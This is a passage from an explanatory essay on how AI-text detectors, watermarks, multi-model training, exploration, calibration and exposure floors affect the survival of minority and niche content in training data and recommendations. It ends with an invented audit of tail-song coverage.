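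The best-known warning about AI detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The misjudged essays had unusually low perplexity, probably because second-language writers often use a smaller vocabulary. False alarms fell when ChatGPT enriched the non-native writers' word choices and rose when it simplified the eighth-graders' words.

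Suppose non-native speakers write 10% of the pages in a collection. If a filter deletes half of their pages and 1% of everyone else's, their share drops to 5.3%.

The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that established authors had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Established authors are not language learners, but GPTZero reports that its version 5.0 also flags none of the 91 non-native essays from the 2023 study. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 91. The essays have also been public for years, so they are no longer a fresh test.

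Independent studies suggest that detectors' bias against non-native writers has shrunk but persists in some cases. Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on student essays. Most flagged English learners more often than native speakers, but the difference was usually small, according to Pindrop, the company behind the study. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose text was no more predictable than that of native speakers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found a small gap on Reddit, where a 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums.

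How much human writing is mistaken for AI text depends on which detector a developer chooses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to one in 200 without losing accuracy, while open-source tools misjudged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's brief on the study (2025). A developer with billions of pages to filter may still prefer a free tool. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of them as AI-generated, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and Log-rank flagged every one. The study had no native-speaker comparison group, so it can't show how biased the tools were against non-native speakers.

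Filtering out machine-made text can make a collection worse if the detector wasn't built for the collection's language. Ozaman tested five public detectors trained on English. One, TMR, flagged 81% of the human Kazakh passages but only 52% of the passages from four common generators. If a tenth of a Kazakh collection were machine-made, deleting everything TMR flags would raise the machine-made share to about 22%. Ozaman then built a detector using Kazakh text, which flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of machine text from known generators, although Ozaman had seen test results when choosing the detector's settings. It caught only 61% of the text from two models built for Kazakh.

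Some of these errors may be hard to remove. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that open detectors recognise text from unfamiliar generators mainly by how predictable it is, so they also flag fluent, formal human prose. One detector could catch 90% of that text only by also flagging 69% of formal human writing from a different collection. None of the fixes Smirnov tried removed these false alarms without weakening detection. Epoch AI's results suggest that commercial detectors largely avoid this problem, at least with polished English.

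Detectors often flag text that a person wrote and an AI polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of abstracts published in 2013–15. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the polished versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of them. After the researchers ran machine-written or polished abstracts through a tool designed to evade detection, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. A strict filter would therefore discard an unusual argument because its author had help with English, while letting disguised spam through. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram's false positives rise sharply when the label "mixed" counts as a detection, so a developer who also discards pages with that label will lose more purely human writing.

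Watermarks let a filter identify AI text without judging its style. In one design, a secret key marks about half of all possible next tokens as "green" at each step, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, with a standard deviation of about seven. A filter that deletes only texts with at least 128 green tokens will wrongly delete about five in 100,000 human texts of that length, whatever the writer's vocabulary. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that watermarking millions of Gemini answers did not noticeably change how users rated them. But a watermark identifies only text from companies that use one, and paraphrasing or translation can erase it.

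### Several models instead of one

Even with good data, a single dominant model can pass its errors on to every successor. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models would do better. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy was trained on its portion and then generated continuations of real passages. They pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

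A single model did best at first, because it learned from all the data. Its perplexity on real Wikipedia text then rose quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four did best with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The best group size grew with the number of rounds and was still growing when the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to 20 rounds. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Adding 10% real text in each round helped the single model most, but the advantage of larger groups still grew over time.

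Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, but can learn something new from another model's text. Once the data are poor, giving each model a smaller portion may also help, because each then trains on a smaller amount of bad text.

The experiment measured average perplexity and did not test whether rare content survived. In theory, splitting the data among models offers almost no protection against losing rare content by chance. If only one document in the collection expresses a view, only one model receives it, and that model's output has about a 37% chance of omitting the view, the same as for a single model trained on everything. Any protection for rare content would have to come from smaller fitting errors or from models deliberately made to differ.

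These models had at most about 350 million parameters, and they generated text with beam search, which suppresses unlikely text. The measure of variety also counts 16 models as 16, however similar their output is. Commercial models learn from overlapping web data and often give similar answers, so a market with ten chatbots may have much less variety than one with ten dissimilar chatbots. Hodel and West recommend subsidies for specialised models that serve minority communities and learn from less common data. Such models would add more variety than models trained on random portions of Wikipedia, but each would start with less data than a general model, and somebody would have to pay for it.

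### Giving obscure items a trial

A recommender needs a different remedy, because a niche song is usually still in the catalogue. The remedy is exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to gather data about them. In the earlier example, a ghazal played once in 25 showings, for an estimated play rate of 4%, lost its slot to a hit with a rate of 5%.

One simple method ranks items by their estimated rate r plus a bonus for uncertainty:

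score = r + √(r(1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of showings. The ghazal's bonus is 3.9 percentage points, for a score of 7.9%. A hit with 100,000 showings gets a bonus of only 0.07 points, so the ghazal wins the slot and the service learns more about it. If only 3% of users would really play the ghazal, its score will typically fall below the hit's after about 70 showings, at a cost of one or two plays. Over a million such songs, the cost exceeds a million plays. The formula also gives no bonus to a song with no plays at all, so practical systems start each item with an assumed average rate.

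Ordinary experiments tend to miss the benefits of exploration because users in the exploring group see more unsuitable items, while the data they generate improve recommendations for everyone, including the comparison group. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), Yi Su and colleagues at Google avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users between the groups. Exploration increased the number of videos that found an audience, and they linked a larger pool of such videos to greater long-term user satisfaction. Many of the videos that benefited may have been new rather than niche, so the result doesn't establish how much minority content gained.

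Exploration can also fail if the service picks the wrong trial audience. If only one user in 200 likes ghazals, a ghazal played to 25 random listeners will probably reach nobody who likes them, and it will look like a failure. Trials work better with people whose listening suggests an interest, but the service needs enough data about them to make that guess.

### Calibration and exposure floors

Exploration helps items on which the service has too little data, while calibration helps tastes that already appear in a user's history but are neglected in the recommendations. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed calibration in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). Suppose 80% of a listener's plays are pop and 20% are ghazals. The ten songs with the highest individual scores may all be pop, because each is a slightly safer choice than the best ghazal. Calibration subtracts a penalty from the list's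 total score that grows as its mix departs from the listener's history, so about two of the ten places go to ghazals.

Diego Feijer and colleagues at Spotify tested a version of this on the service's home page, where past data are overwhelmingly music. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), they report that learning the right mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks for each user and situation increased engagement, particularly with podcasts. Podcasts are a minority of listening on Spotify, but some are famous, and calibrating by broad category can give more exposure to the category's most popular items and none to the rest. Calibration also preserves existing habits, so a listener who has never played a ghazal still won't see one.

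An exposure floor guarantees a group of items a minimum share of places, regardless of the user's history. LinkedIn applied one to its search tool for recruiters. If 40% of the qualified candidates for a job are women, the method places at least two women in the top five and four in the top ten. Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues reported in 2019 that this nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, without a significant change in business measures. LinkedIn then introduced it for all users of the tool.

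A floor for obscure music would be harder to run, because anyone can create an obscure track. If a service reserved 5% of its recommendations for songs with fewer than 1,000 listeners, spammers would have a reason to upload thousands of generated songs. The service would have to check who made each song, or limit the floor to genres and languages it could verify. A quota on the catalogue alone does less than a floor on recommendations, because a film can count towards the quota without being shown to any user. EU law requires video services both to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to give those works prominence.

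Calibration and floors usually re-sort a short list of candidates, so they can't help an item that never reached the list. This matters especially for generative recommenders, whose beam search misses most niche items. Using only past choices, Huang and colleagues tested a remedy that adds niche candidates before the final ranking. It increases response time by 11% to 16%, and it always leaves the recommender's first choice in place, so the niche items it adds can never take the most visible position.

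### A feed without profiling

Users can also switch off personalisation on some services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests). The rule has applied since August 2023 to the first services the European Commission designated, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

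There is little public evidence on how many people choose a non-personalised feed, and the option's design can discourage them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The court also ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice, because the apps kept returning to the personalised feed.

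An experiment from before the law gives some idea of the effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave consenting American users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more from sources with politically mixed audiences. Because the researchers assigned the feeds, the results may not apply to people who choose a chronological feed. The researchers also did not measure exposure to niche content.

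The rule protects users from profiling but doesn't require variety. A list of the most popular videos would comply with the rule, and Netflix's researchers estimated that popularity-based recommendations would make viewing much less diverse. A chronological feed shows posts from small accounts, but only to people who already follow them.

### An audit of the tail

To tell whether a remedy works, a service has to measure results for the tail separately. In the following invented example, a music service replaces its January model with a new one in June. It tests both on the same 10,000 users by hiding each user's next song and checking whether that song appears in the model's top ten recommendations. The tail is the 8,000 least-played songs in a catalogue of 10,000, and niche listeners are users who mostly play tail songs.

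| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, all 10,000 users | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Hit rate, 8,000 users whose next song is popular | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Hit rate, 2,000 users whose next song is in the tail | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Hit rate, 9,000 mainstream listeners | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Hit rate, 1,000 niche listeners | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Tail songs on at least one user's list | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The average is stable because the June model gained 40 hits on popular songs and lost 40 on tail songs. A manager who looked only at the top row would approve the new model, even though tail coverage, the share of tail songs that at least one user saw, fell from 50% to 25%.

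The sample has to include enough users who choose tail songs. A drop from 80 hits to 40 is very unlikely to be chance, but a drop from eight to four, with a tenth as many users, could easily be chance. An auditor may therefore need to include extra niche users and weight the results when calculating the overall average.

The service can count the songs on its users' lists, but an outside auditor may see only a sample, and many songs that users saw will be missing from it. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. A method due to Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen items as

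(items seen once)² ÷ (2 × items seen twice)

Suppose the auditor collects 6,000 recommendations of tail songs from each model. January's sample contains 2,800 different songs, 1,200 of them seen once and 600 seen twice. The formula adds at least 1,200 unseen songs, for a total of 4,000. June's sample contains 1,700 different songs, 600 of them seen once and 600 seen twice. The formula adds 300, for a total of 2,000. The raw count falls by 39%, but estimated coverage falls by half.

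A misspelt title or an invented song usually appears only once, which can inflate the estimate of the unseen tail, so the auditor should check items seen only once against the catalogue. A similar audit of a language model would group test questions by how often their subjects occur in human text, and check that rare claims are true before counting them as variety.

The service then has to find out where the 2,000 missing songs dropped out. If they were among the candidates but ranked too low, calibration or a floor could bring them back. If they never became candidates, the service has to change how it searches the catalogue. If the model rated them poorly after a handful of showings, the service needs to show them to more people to learn whether anyone wants them.
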